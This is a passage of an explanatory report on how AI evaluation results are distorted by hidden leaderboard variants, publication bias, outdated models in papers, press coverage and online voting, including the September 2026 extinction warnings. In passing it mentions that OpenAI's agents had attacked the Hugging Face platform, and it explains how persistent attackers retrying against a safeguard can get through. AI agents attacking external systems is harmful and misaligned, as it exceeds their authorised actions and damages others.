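A leaderboard shows a model's lead but not how many variants its maker tried or how similar they were. Yang and Chen therefore calculate how many hidden variants it would take for the lead to stop being good evidence.

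They begin by dividing the lead over a rival by the lead's standard error. With only one variant, the lead passes the usual statistical test if this ratio, called z, is above about 1.64. A model no better than its rival would pass only 5% of the time. Hidden variants give a company more chances to pass by luck. If it had 27 variants, none better than the rival, and their leads were independent, the probability that at least one would pass would be 1 − 0.95^27, or 75%. To bring that down to 5%, the threshold for z has to rise.

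Correlated variants require a smaller rise in the threshold. In Yang and Chen's examples, 27 correlated variants needed the same threshold as between 5 and 19 independent variants. For each value of the correlation, ρ, the researchers find the largest number of variants at which the lead would still pass the threshold, and plot these numbers as a sensitivity curve. If the curve shows 17 variants at a correlation of 0.56, the lead still counts as evidence provided the company tried no more than 17 variants and every pair had a correlation of at least 0.56. Readers can't tell from the curve how many variants the company actually tried.

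Yang and Chen applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average score on six benchmarks. The top model's lead on the board's first version had a z of 2.61. That lead would survive 11 hidden variants whatever their correlation, 13 if the correlation were at least 0.42, and 17 if it were at least 0.56 (the researchers' low and middle reference values). It would survive 27 only if the correlation were at least 0.69, or 0.85 after further allowances for estimation error. The third-ranked model's lead failed with as few as three variants, while one lead on the board's second version, with a z of 3.01, survived 27 under every adjustment. The number 27 comes from Meta's tests on Arena and is only a reference point here, because nobody knows how many variants the developers on this board tried.

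Yang and Chen examined 394 claims that a model was better than the one ranked just below it, and 391 lacked statistical support even before they corrected for selection among hidden variants. The median lead was about a sixth of its standard error. Adjacent models in a ranking of 395 are bound to have similar scores, and models a hundred places apart may still differ clearly. But a developer that announces its model has overtaken the one directly above it has usually given no good evidence that its model is better.

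For the few leads large enough to survive, the estimated inflation depends heavily on the correlation, which is hard to determine even with full access to the variants. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small Qwen model and averaged their scores on GSM8K, a school maths test, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The correlation was 0.46 when they treated only the choice of individual questions as a source of chance. GSM8K has 1,319 questions against MMLU's 14,042, so luck affects it more, and it produced 91% of the chance variation in the average. When they also treated MMLU's choice of subjects as a matter of chance, the correlation rose to 0.92. In the earlier example with 27 variants, that would cut the inflation from 2.2 points to 0.85 if σ stayed at 1.5, though adding a source of chance would normally change σ too.

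The method also assumes that a company chooses all its variants before seeing any scores. If it adjusts the model in response to each result and tries again, as developers often do, the guarantee no longer applies.

### When one success is enough

A lucky leaderboard score misleads people because it overstates how well the model will perform when they use it. But when someone needs only one success, it doesn't matter whether luck produced it.

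If a system succeeds at a task 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so it has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

The single-try rate of 30% is the relevant one for anyone who has to act on the first answer. A patient who asks a chatbot about a drug dose can't tell which of ten answers is correct, and a business whose agent pays the wrong supplier has already sent the money.

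The 97% is relevant when people can recognise a success and failures do them little harm. A programmer with reliable automatic checks can ask for ten repairs and keep one that passes. An attacker trying to break into a server may also need only one success, and can often try far more than ten times. If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 independent attempts will get through. Reporting only the 99% would then make the system look much safer than it is.

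However, retrying can be risky for attackers. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of success, and after each failure there is a 20% chance that the defender notices and locks the attacker out. The probability of succeeding within ten attempts is then 68%, compared with 97% if the defender never notices.

Attempts may also be far from independent. A system with an average success rate of 30% might always succeed on three tasks in ten and never on the other seven, in which case ten tries per task would still solve only 30% of them. If it instead succeeded 60% of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest, ten tries would solve about 50%. A system that averages 30% on single tries could therefore solve anywhere from 30% to 97% of tasks when given ten tries at each, so testers who want to know what a persistent attacker could do have to repeat each task and report the results task by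 task.

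## Which findings do researchers write up and publish?

A university researcher who spends time repeating a test task by task may have little to show for it. Machine learning researchers usually earn publications and citations by presenting a new method that scores higher than existing ones on a well-known benchmark. A team that reruns someone else's experiment and gets the same answer has nothing new to report. When a team's own idea fails, the researchers often can't tell whether the idea or the code was wrong, which makes the failure hard to write up. Researchers also have to hurry, because a rival group may publish first, and the online accounts that promote new papers are unlikely to promote a second one on the same subject.

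The people who invent a method usually also run the comparison that shows it is the best. They hope their method will do best, and they have many choices to make before they get a result.

### How a method comes out ahead

A team may spend weeks adjusting its own method's settings and then run a rival method with the defaults, or pick a rival that better methods overtook years ago. It can choose the benchmark, prompt or harness after seeing which gives its method the biggest lead, or report only the part of a benchmark on which its method won. None of this requires dishonesty. Researchers are more likely to look for a mistake in the code after a disappointing score than after a pleasing one, so they are more likely to fix mistakes that lower a score than mistakes that raise it.

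The winner's curse can also make a method look better than an equally good rival. Training involves random numbers, so the same method gets a slightly different score each time it is trained. Suppose two methods are equally good and their scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point. If a team runs its own method five times and reports the best score, but runs the rival only once, its method will score higher five times in six, and its average lead will be about 1.2 points.

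A team can leave out unfavorable results or whole studies. If its method beats existing ones on five benchmarks and does worse on three, the paper may report only the five. A team that finds a popular prompting trick makes no difference may drop the project without publishing, and other groups may then spend months finding out the same thing.

These habits are rarely visible in the finished paper, so it is hard to tell how common most of them are. Comparisons against weak methods are easier to detect, because researchers have to name the method they beat.

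### A physicist's failed experiments

In *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, McGreivy describes his own experience in plasma physics. He switched to machine learning in 2018 as a doctoral student at Princeton, mainly for the higher salaries, better job prospects and prestige. He began with a widely cited method, the physics-informed neural network, which is trained to satisfy the equations that describe a physical system. The paper that introduced the method showed it working on several classic problems. When he tried it on a different but very simple equation, the answers were badly wrong until he had tuned the method extensively. On slightly harder equations, no amount of tuning helped. A friend at another university had also tried the method and failed.

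He presented these failures only as a poster at an obscure conference. By his account, four years passed before anyone published a paper on how the method fails. That paper had almost 1,000 citations when he wrote, which suggested to him that many other scientists had had the same problems. The original paper had about 14,000 citations.

McGreivy and his supervisor later reviewed 76 papers that claimed AI could beat a standard method at solving the equations of fluid mechanics. In 60 of them (79%), the authors had compared AI with a weak version of the standard method or had not compared the two on equal terms. Every paper that reported a large speedup was among the 60. When McGreivy compared AI with better standard methods, AI was at most slightly faster.

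The 79% figure applies to one subfield, and it comes from a researcher whose own project had disappointed him. Stephan Hoyer, who leads a team at Google Research, had independently reached similar conclusions. Johannes Brandstetter, who co-founded a company that sells AI-driven simulations, still expects the methods to do better on complex industrial problems.

The models were also special-purpose, unlike a chatbot. *The new AI for science is different* argues that it is a mistake to group such narrow methods with systems based on language models, such as Google's algorithm-discovery system AlphaEvolve. This difference is a good reason not to apply the 79% figure to language models. But a student whose chatbot experiment fails faces the same choice between writing it up and starting something more promising.

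### How many null results should there be?

Researchers can estimate how many null results a field ought to produce, even though nobody can count the failures that were never written up. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) did this for political science in *It must be very hard to publish null results*. They used a language model to extract information from 101,475 articles published since 2010 in 156 journals, after checking on a sample that it did this better than trained graduate students. Among the abstracts of the 39,820 articles that used statistics, 1.7% reported only null results and 94% reported at least one statistically significant effect.

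Briggs and colleagues assume that three-quarters of the hypotheses political scientists test are true, that a typical study has a 25% chance of detecting a true effect, and that a test of a false hypothesis gives a positive result 5% of the time. Under these assumptions, 20% of tests give positive results (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.05) and 80% give null results. If each study runs five independent tests, about 33% of studies (0.8^5) should find nothing. To match the smaller share observed, a study that finds nothing must have only about a 4% chance of being published with a null result in its abstract. Other plausible assumptions change the figures, but the researchers estimate that significant results are at least ten times, and perhaps a hundred times, as likely to appear as null ones.

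The calculation can't separate authors' choices from editors', but an older study by Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) could, because it followed a set of survey experiments whether or not they were published. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) reports that strong results in that set were 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published and 60 points more likely to be written up. Much of the filtering therefore happened before an editor saw the results. In political science, a larger share of abstracts report only null results when the study was preregistered, meaning that the authors recorded their plans in advance, but that share is still only 6.3%.

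None of this evidence measures AI research. The Oxford-led review of benchmarks found that machine-learning papers often skip statistical tests, so a filter based on statistical significance can't work in quite the same way. The nearest equivalent in AI is whether a new method beats the old ones. The political science figures show how strong a filter can become when authors expect editors to want positive results, but they don't show whether the filter in AI is weaker or stronger.

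### Defeats and costs in AI-for-science papers

AI researchers do publish some unfavorable results. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (Manso, Fu and Thompson, 2026) collects 2,507 comparisons between methods of scientific analysis from 268 papers published between 2000 and early 2025. In 1,122 of the comparisons, a neural network replaced a conventional method. The neural network cost more without performing better in 19.3% of these cases, and performed worse without costing more in another 13.9%. However, the papers averaged about nine comparisons each, so many of the unfavorable results may come from papers whose main result was a success.

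Fewer than half of the comparisons (45.3%) gave a figure for the computing required. Authors might report this figure only when it makes AI look good. Manso and colleagues looked for one form of this by checking whether comparisons gave a figure more often when AI had outperformed the method it replaced. They found no sign of this (p = 0.814, where a value below 0.05 would usually count as evidence of a difference).

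The test is narrow. It sorts the comparisons by AI's performance, although authors would most want to hide a high cost. The collection also excludes papers that said nothing about cost. The researchers could calculate a cost ratio for 46% of the comparisons with scientific simulations, where AI is usually cheaper, but for only 36% of those with statistical methods, where AI usually costs more. Different customs between fields may explain this gap, but selective reporting could also produce it.

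### Tests of outdated models

Most of the pressures described so far favour results in which AI does well. Slow academic publishing can have the opposite effect. AI companies release new models every few weeks or months, and a paper may take much longer to appear, so better models may already have replaced the one it describes.

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured how far the models tested in academic papers trail the best model available. They searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly work, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models, and found 112,303. A DeepSeek model picked out the 18,574 that tested a named model on a practical task, for example in medicine, law, education or programming. For each paper, the researchers looked up the strongest tested model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into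 one scale, and subtracted it from the score of the best model publicly available at the time of the test.

The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. The best models improved by about 12.5 points a year over most of the period, so the typical paper was about ten months of progress behind them. The gap also widened by about 4 points a year. In the first quarter of 2026, the strongest model in a paper was most often GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024.

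The gap is positive, as expected, because a team can't test a better model than the best one available. Its estimated size depends on a guess about test dates, since only 18.4% of the 4,757 papers whose full text the researchers could use for this purpose reported when the tests took place. For the others, the researchers assumed a date 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later. Assuming an earlier date makes the gap smaller, because fewer strong rivals existed then.

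| Assumed date of tests, where the paper gives none | Median gap in points |
|---|---|
| Day of publication | 14.84 |
| 180 days before publication | 10.45 |
| 365 days before publication | 3.83 |
| No assumption (only the 746 papers with usable stated dates) | 3.52 |

In papers with stated dates, the gap is only a third as large as the main estimate. Perhaps tests are usually run about a year before publication rather than six months, which would explain why the last two rows are so close. Or researchers who are careful enough to give a date may also choose newer models. The dated papers are not a cross-section, since 28% of medical papers gave a date but only 5% of programming papers did. The lag is real, because the gap stayed positive and kept growing under every dating assumption and on two other scales of model ability, but its size could be anywhere from about 3.5 to 15 points.

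Some teams tested a weaker model when a stronger one from the same family was already available. Gringras and Salahshoor found 4,014 such papers, counting only pairs of models released within 90 days of each other. The median difference between the two models was 12.63 points. Most of these papers used GPT-3.5 Turbo when GPT-4 was available, and the listed release dates for those two models are exactly 90 days apart. When the researchers changed GPT-4's release date by one day to match OpenAI's, the median fell to 8.54 points. Teams may have chosen weaker models because of price or limited access, but the study didn't test this.

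A paper that tests an old model need not mislead anyone if its conclusion names the model. But Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" or language models in general, and the share seems to be rising. In their invented example, doctors test the small model GPT-4o mini without tools, web search or a reasoning mode. The doctors write in their abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper reports that "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". Readers often can't find out which settings a study used. Among papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts said whether it was on, which is one reason Gringras and Salahshoor propose a reporting checklist.

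A team that tests a dozen leading models has some grounds for a general conclusion about AI, but the 52.5% figure doesn't distinguish that team from one that tested a single cheap model. A stricter measure counts papers that were at least 12 points behind, fell short in how they tested the model or described its settings, and drew a general conclusion without comparing the model with people. In fields where such a comparison would be expected, 8.9% of papers had all of these faults.

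The data didn't support another of the researchers' predictions, that unfavourable findings would come from more outdated models than favourable ones. The gap was 0.29 points smaller for papers with negative conclusions than for papers with positive ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger.

Gringras and Salahshoor warn that a finding can still be true even if it comes from a model behind the frontier. They didn't rerun any of the tests, and a newer model might fail in the same way. But a stronger model can usually do what an older one could, and it may also succeed where the older one failed. Outdated papers are therefore more likely to understate what current AI can do than to overstate it, even if each paper was right about the model it tested.

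### What AI research systems inherit

Researchers have begun to use AI systems that search the literature, propose hypotheses, run experiments and draft papers. If published papers leave out most failures, these systems are unlikely to learn about them. Chauhan argues that the systems could make the problem worse, and first estimates how much a field's literature overstates its success. In psychology, about 92% of published hypotheses appear to succeed, but only about 36% of findings held up when researchers repeated 100 studies, a gap of 56 percentage points.

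An AI research system might add to this distortion in several ways. A search for evidence about a hypothesis tends to bring up abstracts that support it, since papers reporting failure may use different words. When language models summarise papers, they often state the scientific conclusions more broadly than the originals do. If another model judges the resulting ideas, it may rate those that sound fluent and confident more highly. For example, a system asked how to improve people's self-control could find many early papers on "ego depletion", the theory that self-control runs down with use. If it missed the large multi-laboratory study that later found little support for the theory, it might recommend a line of research that had already failed.

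Chauhan assigns these steps multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, for a combined amplification of 2.18. The multipliers are assumptions loosely based on other research, and nobody measured them in a working system. Multiplying psychology's 56 points by 2.18 gives 122 points, which is more than two percentages can differ by, so Chauhan treats the result as an index rather than a probability. The figure is best ignored, but the concern behind it is reasonable, especially if papers written by AI systems later become source material for other systems. Researchers could test it directly by giving the same system two collections of papers, one with the failed replications and one without, and comparing the hypotheses it proposes.

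## What do news organisations cover, and whose word do they take?

Few people read research papers or system cards, so much of what the public knows about AI results comes from journalists. A reporter who wants to write about AI needs a reason for an editor to run the story today and someone who can explain it, and AI companies can easily supply both.

### From announcement to article

Many AI stories begin with a product launch. The company may brief some reporters in advance under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time. An embargo can improve an article by giving reporters time to read the documents and call an outside expert. But the company decides whom to brief and what to tell them, and a reporter may have little or no time to try the model. When the embargo ends, many outlets publish at once. An outlet that spends another week checking the company's figures will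 publish after most readers have lost interest.

Marisa Porto, who holds a chair in local news at the University of North Carolina, considers speed the biggest problem in AI coverage. In Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, she says that "the system rewards what's new to the marketplace" and that follow-up reporting is missing. It takes time to find out whether a product worked or whether anyone adopted it, and by then reporters have often moved on to the next launch.

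When reporters follow up on only a few launch claims, readers can come to think AI products work better or worse than they do. Suppose reporters cover 50 launch claims in a year and 15 turn out to be wrong. If they go back to five picked at random, readers will probably hear about one or two of the failures and may go on believing the other false claims. If they instead go back to five that failed embarrassingly, every follow-up story will be about a failure, and readers may conclude that AI products hardly ever work.

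There are fewer specialist reporters who might spot a problem on launch day. J. Scott Brennen, a communication scholar who has led studies of AI news, pointed in 2018 to cuts in science and technology reporting. A reporter who covers AI alongside banking and transport may not notice when two scores in an announcement come from different harnesses, as Astra's 99.9% and its predecessor's 7.8% did.

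Felix Simon, who researches AI and journalism, told Straight Arrow News that reporters tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny. He also thinks they concentrate on big model releases and underestimate the effects AI already has. Charlie Warzel, who writes about technology for *The Atlantic*, described a "swarming effect" in which reporters see a subject all over their own social media feeds and feel that everyone is talking about it. A reader may then find the same claim in ten outlets and think it is well established, even though all ten reporters relied on the same announcement.

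Editors look for conflict and threat as well as novelty. Warzel said some of the most prominent people in AI had encouraged the swarming by telling the public that their products would put most people out of work. Nielsen writes in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt has documented what she calls an "AI panic", in which journalists put possible human extinction ahead of present problems such as discrimination.

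Simon, Porto and Warzel know the trade well, but they were giving their impressions. To find out how common these habits are, researchers use content analysis, in which people or software record the same features of many articles.

### Who gets quoted

The best-known figures are from 2018, four years before ChatGPT. In *An Industry-Led Debate*, a study for the Reuters Institute, a centre for journalism research at Oxford, Brennen and Nielsen examined eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. Of the unique sources, 33% came from industry and about 17% were academics. According to the study's press release, the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), most of the industry sources were chief executives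 or other senior managers, and industry sources outnumbered government sources six to one. Elon Musk was mentioned in 12% of the articles.

Company executives are sometimes the only people who know how a product works, so reporters have good reason to call them. But executives are unlikely to volunteer the tests that went badly. An outside academic with no stake in the answer may know which question to ask.

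In *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019), Brennen, Schulz and colleagues looked at which academics get into the news. They used Google Scholar to list the 150 most cited AI researchers with university email addresses in Britain, and another 150 in the United States. They counted how often 34 British and 80 American outlets mentioned each person between September 1980 and September 2019, and checked who also had an industry affiliation.

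| | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers with an industry affiliation, out of 150 | 20 | 29 |
| Their share of news mentions | 56.6% | 71.9% |
| Their share of academic citations | 15.0% | 19.3% |
| Share of mentions going to the ten most mentioned | 76.9% | 70.0% |
| Share of mentions going to the ten most cited | 7.5% | 3.6% |
| Researchers with no mentions at all | 92 | 84 |

Simple averages from these figures show that researchers with an industry affiliation got about eight times as many mentions as other researchers in Britain, and about eleven times as many in the United States. The researchers who did the study also used a statistical model that accounts for citations, field, career length and gender, and it gives much higher ratios of 34.6 for Britain and 20.6 for the United States. They warn that the model is very uncertain, and a few celebrities could have a large effect on it,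 since 12 of the 300 people studied received 64.1% of all the mentions.

Academics with company ties may get more news coverage because companies have large press offices that promote their researchers, but companies also hire academics who are already famous. Brennen and colleagues suggest both explanations, and their data can't separate them. Their list leaves out people who work only for companies, so it doesn't show how often reporters quote them.

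Interviews with British technology journalists help explain why so few people get most of the attention. Finding a new expert takes time, and the expert may be dull or slow to reply, so reporters go back to people who have given them good quotes before. Some journalists at tabloids and online outlets had traffic targets, which encouraged them to return to reliable subjects. Some admitted to reusing quotes from press releases or other outlets' articles, so a single interview could put a researcher into many stories.

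### Mistakes that begin in the press release

Some of the journalists strongly denied writing stories from press releases, while others said they did so regularly. One estimated getting at least one email a day that mentioned AI.

A reporter who copies a press release also copies its mistakes. The release for the 2018 study states that 33% of articles "were based on industry sources", but 33% was industry's share of the sources. If every article had quoted one executive and two professors, industry would have supplied a third of the sources but appeared in every article.

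The best evidence on how often press releases and news stories exaggerate research comes from health news. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011 with the scientific papers they described and the 668 resulting news stories. They counted a release or story as exaggerated if it went further than the paper in giving readers advice, claiming cause and effect from a correlation, or drawing conclusions about people from research on animals.

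| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it, if the release did | News stories that had it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| From animals to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The last column shows that reporters also exaggerated when the release had not, but much less often. If both kinds of release led to the same number of stories on average, about 70% of the stories that exaggerated cause and effect would have followed a release that had already done so (0.33 × 0.81 ≈ 0.27, compared with 0.67 × 0.18 ≈ 0.12). Sumner and colleagues found little evidence that exaggerated releases got more coverage, so press officers may have gained nothing by exaggerating.

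The study was observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration. Some research is easy to overstate, and a press officer and a reporter might each have done so independently. But if reporters often worked from the releases, as British technology reporters admitted doing, copying probably explains much of the pattern.

The problem could be worse with AI companies' announcements. These university releases publicised peer-reviewed papers, and a careful reporter could read the paper and notice where the release differed from it. An AI launch may have no such paper behind it. The company is also selling the product it describes, and may be the only organisation that has tested it.

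### Hype, caution or drama?

News organisations' dependence on industry for stories and quotes could make their coverage too favourable, and much of the older research suggests that coverage was too favourable. Nielsen cites a review of 30 studies of AI in the news, by Saba Rebecca Brause and her co-authors, that found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". He also cites a Canadian team that found technology news optimistic and critical voices rare. Most of this research predates the boom in generative AI, but the Pulitzer Center (2025), which supports journalism, still blamed industry and media narratives for spreading hype without critical scrutiny.

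People in the technology industry have often made the opposite complaint, that reporters are obsessed with killer robots. Early research on British headlines about generative AI suggests why both complaints persist, because the headlines alternated between promises that the technology would solve society's problems and warnings of imminent danger.

João Magalhães and Rik Smit challenged the idea that journalists simply hype AI. They studied coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023, which includes ChatGPT's release. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found that the coverage showed fascination with the technology but also tension and uncertainty about where it would lead. All three papers often compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. They portrayed what Magalhães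 and Smit call a "technological drama", in which AI's arrival was unavoidable but its course was open, with governments, companies, experts and citizens fighting over it.

Magalhães argues that newspapers served the big technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable, and that they should have given more space to people who want to resist it. A newspaper can therefore print frightening stories about AI and still take the companies' word on the most important point, that the technology is coming whatever anyone does.

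*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) also found that American newspapers' coverage of AI was mostly cautious and dealt more with everyday uses and present effects than with speculation about the future. The study analysed 208 articles published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students recorded 40 features of each article, including the costs and benefits it mentioned, the people it cited and whether it used grandiose language. Their agreement on a trial set was high, generally above 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

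However, articles were more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were those who developed or sold it. That fits the suspicion that companies' views shape the coverage, although reporters may also seek outside comment mainly when they already have doubts. The year was also quiet for AI news. Coverage in the three papers had declined after a peak in 2019 and did not surge until 2023, so the caution may not have lasted.

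These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. The 2018 study recorded what prompted articles and who spoke in them. Vicsek and colleagues looked at tone and counted only extremely positive expectations as hype, while other researchers also include exaggerated fears. An article prompted by a product launch can quote the chief executive and still be cautious about the product. An article can also be gloomy but uncritical, if it repeats the chief executive's fears without questioning them.

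Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, sampled AI coverage from November 2020 to November 2022 in one quality paper and one tabloid from each of Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States. Business people and scientists featured prominently as speakers, and journalists supplied much of the context. Articles mostly discussed progress and economic consequences, usually favourably, and gave ethics little space. The researchers also compared human readers with software, which exaggerated the role of politicians because it counted people whom an article named but didn't quote.

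Coverage of newer models is harder to assess. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026) describes an analysis of 12,000 articles published in 2025 by 500 leading outlets in 37 markets. The firm rated 57% of the coverage positive, with spikes around model launches, big conferences and investment announcements. OpenAI received 22% of the coverage of individual companies and Anthropic 4%. Chief executives made up 43% of the leading groups of commentators.

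Those figures suggest that launches and company bosses still had a great deal of influence in 2025. But Carma sells media monitoring to businesses, and it didn't measure the same things as the 2018 research. Its shares are of the leading commentator groups, not of all sources, and a spike in positive coverage after launches doesn't show what proportion of articles were about them. The two sets of figures therefore can't show whether reporters now depend on industry more or less than they did in 2018.

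### The extinction warnings of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself, and said AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Two Anthropic colleagues backed him, according to TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*. Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and Samuel Marks said that more senior employees were generally more worried. Coxon's thread drew more than 170 million views, and television programmes rushed to book him.

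Coxon's message was old. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* points out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book of such warnings in 2014, and that Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky published another in 2025. But Coxon gave newsrooms a new event centred on a person, less than two months after OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. A researcher who had held the same views for ten years without leaving the job would have had trouble getting on television that week.

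Prospect complained that journalists had hardly questioned where the claims came from and had assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. Its example was the BBC's *Newsnight*, where the Nobel prizewinner Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" and the presenter answered only, "Wow. Oh my god." The linguist Emily Bender objected that the coverage treated industry insiders as experts, whether they promoted AI or feared it, but ignored outside critics or labelled them sceptics.

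Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, was much harsher. He wrote that Coxon had offered "zero evidence", had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and had helped the industry exaggerate what its software could do. In his view, the story distracted people from pollution, lost jobs and political corruption. Some of this is fair, but Bode also accuses the press of reporting that software had gained human-level awareness, and Coxon of believing it had become sentient. The statements that made Coxon famous are about what AI might do by the end of the decade and what its makers believe, not about whether software is already aware or sentient.

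The case for giving the warnings so much space came mostly from people who thought the danger was real. The news site Zeteo published an essay by Soares, who argued that people must heed the warning signs immediately, and followed it with a sceptical reply by Marx, *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*. According to *Las advertencias de extinción de la IA dominan los titulares*, a Spanish-language column in Formosa Deportiva, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, but did not think the chance of disaster was so high. An editor could also argue that such warnings are news even if they prove wrong. If several engineers at an aircraft maker said its planes might crash, and its chief executive largely agreed, newspapers would report the warning before any crash happened.

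The comparison is limited because engineers can calculate the risk of a crash from past flights and tests. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that nobody can do this for human extinction, so a figure such as 10% is guesswork that looks like mathematics. But it calls the fears sincere and says it would be unwise to dismiss them completely. It also rejects the theory that the warnings were marketing, because they could lead to pauses that would cost AI companies revenue and disrupt their plans to sell shares. Sceptics reply that frightening claims make the products sound powerful, and that new rules could protect the leading companies from competitors. A warning could have all of these effects whether or not it was true.

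Reporters also had reason to ask who was arranging the publicity. The news site Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm linked to AI-safety advocates had helped get Coxon interviews, citing two people familiar with the matter and an email seeking to book him for September 9. Coxon had told Fox News that he had not worked with third parties on his campaign, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. Neither he nor the firm immediately responded to Pirate Wires, and the report rests on that one outlet's sources. The report doesn't dispute what he said about the risk, but if it is accurate, his warning reached reporters partly through the kind of professional help companies use to launch products.

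Neither side counted articles, and the critics chose striking examples, so the dispute can't show how credulous the coverage was overall. Formosa Deportiva's column says that most of the media had not joined the pessimists, but that the volume of stories had still created a sense of crisis. It also expresses doubt that reporters who cover everything from politics to war could judge a threat on which the technology industry disagrees.

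Reporters could still check parts of the story. Coxon's most quoted sentence was about what people who build AI believe, so reporters could ask more of them, including those who had never posted about it. Employees who thought the risk negligible had less reason to speak up that week. Reporters could also ask the believers for their evidence. The attack on Hugging Face was documented, so a reporter could establish what the agents had done and then ask how anyone reasons from that to the death of everyone on Earth.

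## How do votes and shares decide which results get seen?

Coxon posted his warning on X without needing an editor, and other users spread it. Test results can spread the same way, as links, charts or screenshots. Some sites also let users vote, and their software uses the votes to select what the next visitor sees.

### How early votes buy visibility

Four voting sites carry a lot of discussion about AI. Hacker News is a news board popular with programmers, and Reddit is a collection of forums on thousands of subjects. LessWrong, a site about reasoning and AI, and the Effective Altruism Forum, for people who want to do as much good as they can, both have many members who worry about AI risk. On all four, members vote for posts they like, and the front page favours posts that are popular and recent. LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum also give more weight to votes from members whose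 own writing has earned many votes.

Suppose a site ranks posts by their votes divided by the square of their age in hours. A post with ten votes after one hour then ties with a post that has 90 votes after three hours. Posts that get votes quickly move to the top of the page, where more people see them and can vote for them. Posts that start slowly drop out of sight before more people can vote for them.

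This feedback can leave two equally good posts with different vote totals. Suppose posts A and B start with one vote each, and the chance that a post gets the next vote equals its share of the votes so far. The first new vote is equally likely to go to either. If A gets it, A has two of the three votes and a 2/3 chance of getting the next one. The chance that A gets both new votes is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The chance that B gets both is also 1/3, which leaves a 1/3 chance that each post gets one.

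The pattern continues however many people vote. When the posts have 100 votes between them, A is equally likely to have any number from 1 to 99. In the long run, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. A ends with at least 90% of the votes in a tenth of cases, and so does B, so one of them wins that heavily in a fifth of cases. If voters tossed coins instead, a split of 90 to 10 would almost never happen.

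Even a small head start has a large effect. If four friends of the author vote for A before anyone else arrives, A starts with five votes to one, and its chance of finishing ahead rises from 50% to about 97%. Authors can also pay for a head start. On GitHub, where programmers publish code, users give stars to projects they like. A developer who buys a few hundred stars can make a new AI tool look as if many programmers already like it.

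The example assumes that voters ignore quality. Real readers notice it, which should make it harder for bad posts to win. But the top post may attract a larger share of attention than of votes. If it does, one of two equally good posts will eventually get nearly all the votes.

### Songs, comments and economics papers

Social influence, the effect that seeing other people's choices has on one's own, is hard to measure on an ordinary website because a popular post may simply be good. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, addressed this by letting the same market develop several times. They put 48 songs by unknown bands on a website and recruited 14,341 participants, mostly through a site for teenagers. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. Others also saw how often earlier visitors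 had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly assigned this second group to eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts.

In all eight worlds, downloads were more concentrated on the popular songs than when people chose without seeing download counts. The same song also did better in some worlds than in others, although the listeners were similar. Both effects were stronger when the researchers listed the songs in order of popularity, as a voting site does, instead of arranging them randomly in a grid.

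Quality still mattered. The researchers measured it by a song's popularity among people who couldn't see the counts. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity ranking that visitors saw. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

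In a study published in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested social influence on a working news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they randomly altered the ratings of 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. A comment given a false upvote was 32% more likely to get another upvote from the next person who saw it. If five readers in a hundred would normally have upvoted it, between six and seven would do so after the false upvote. Its average rating ended up 25% higher.

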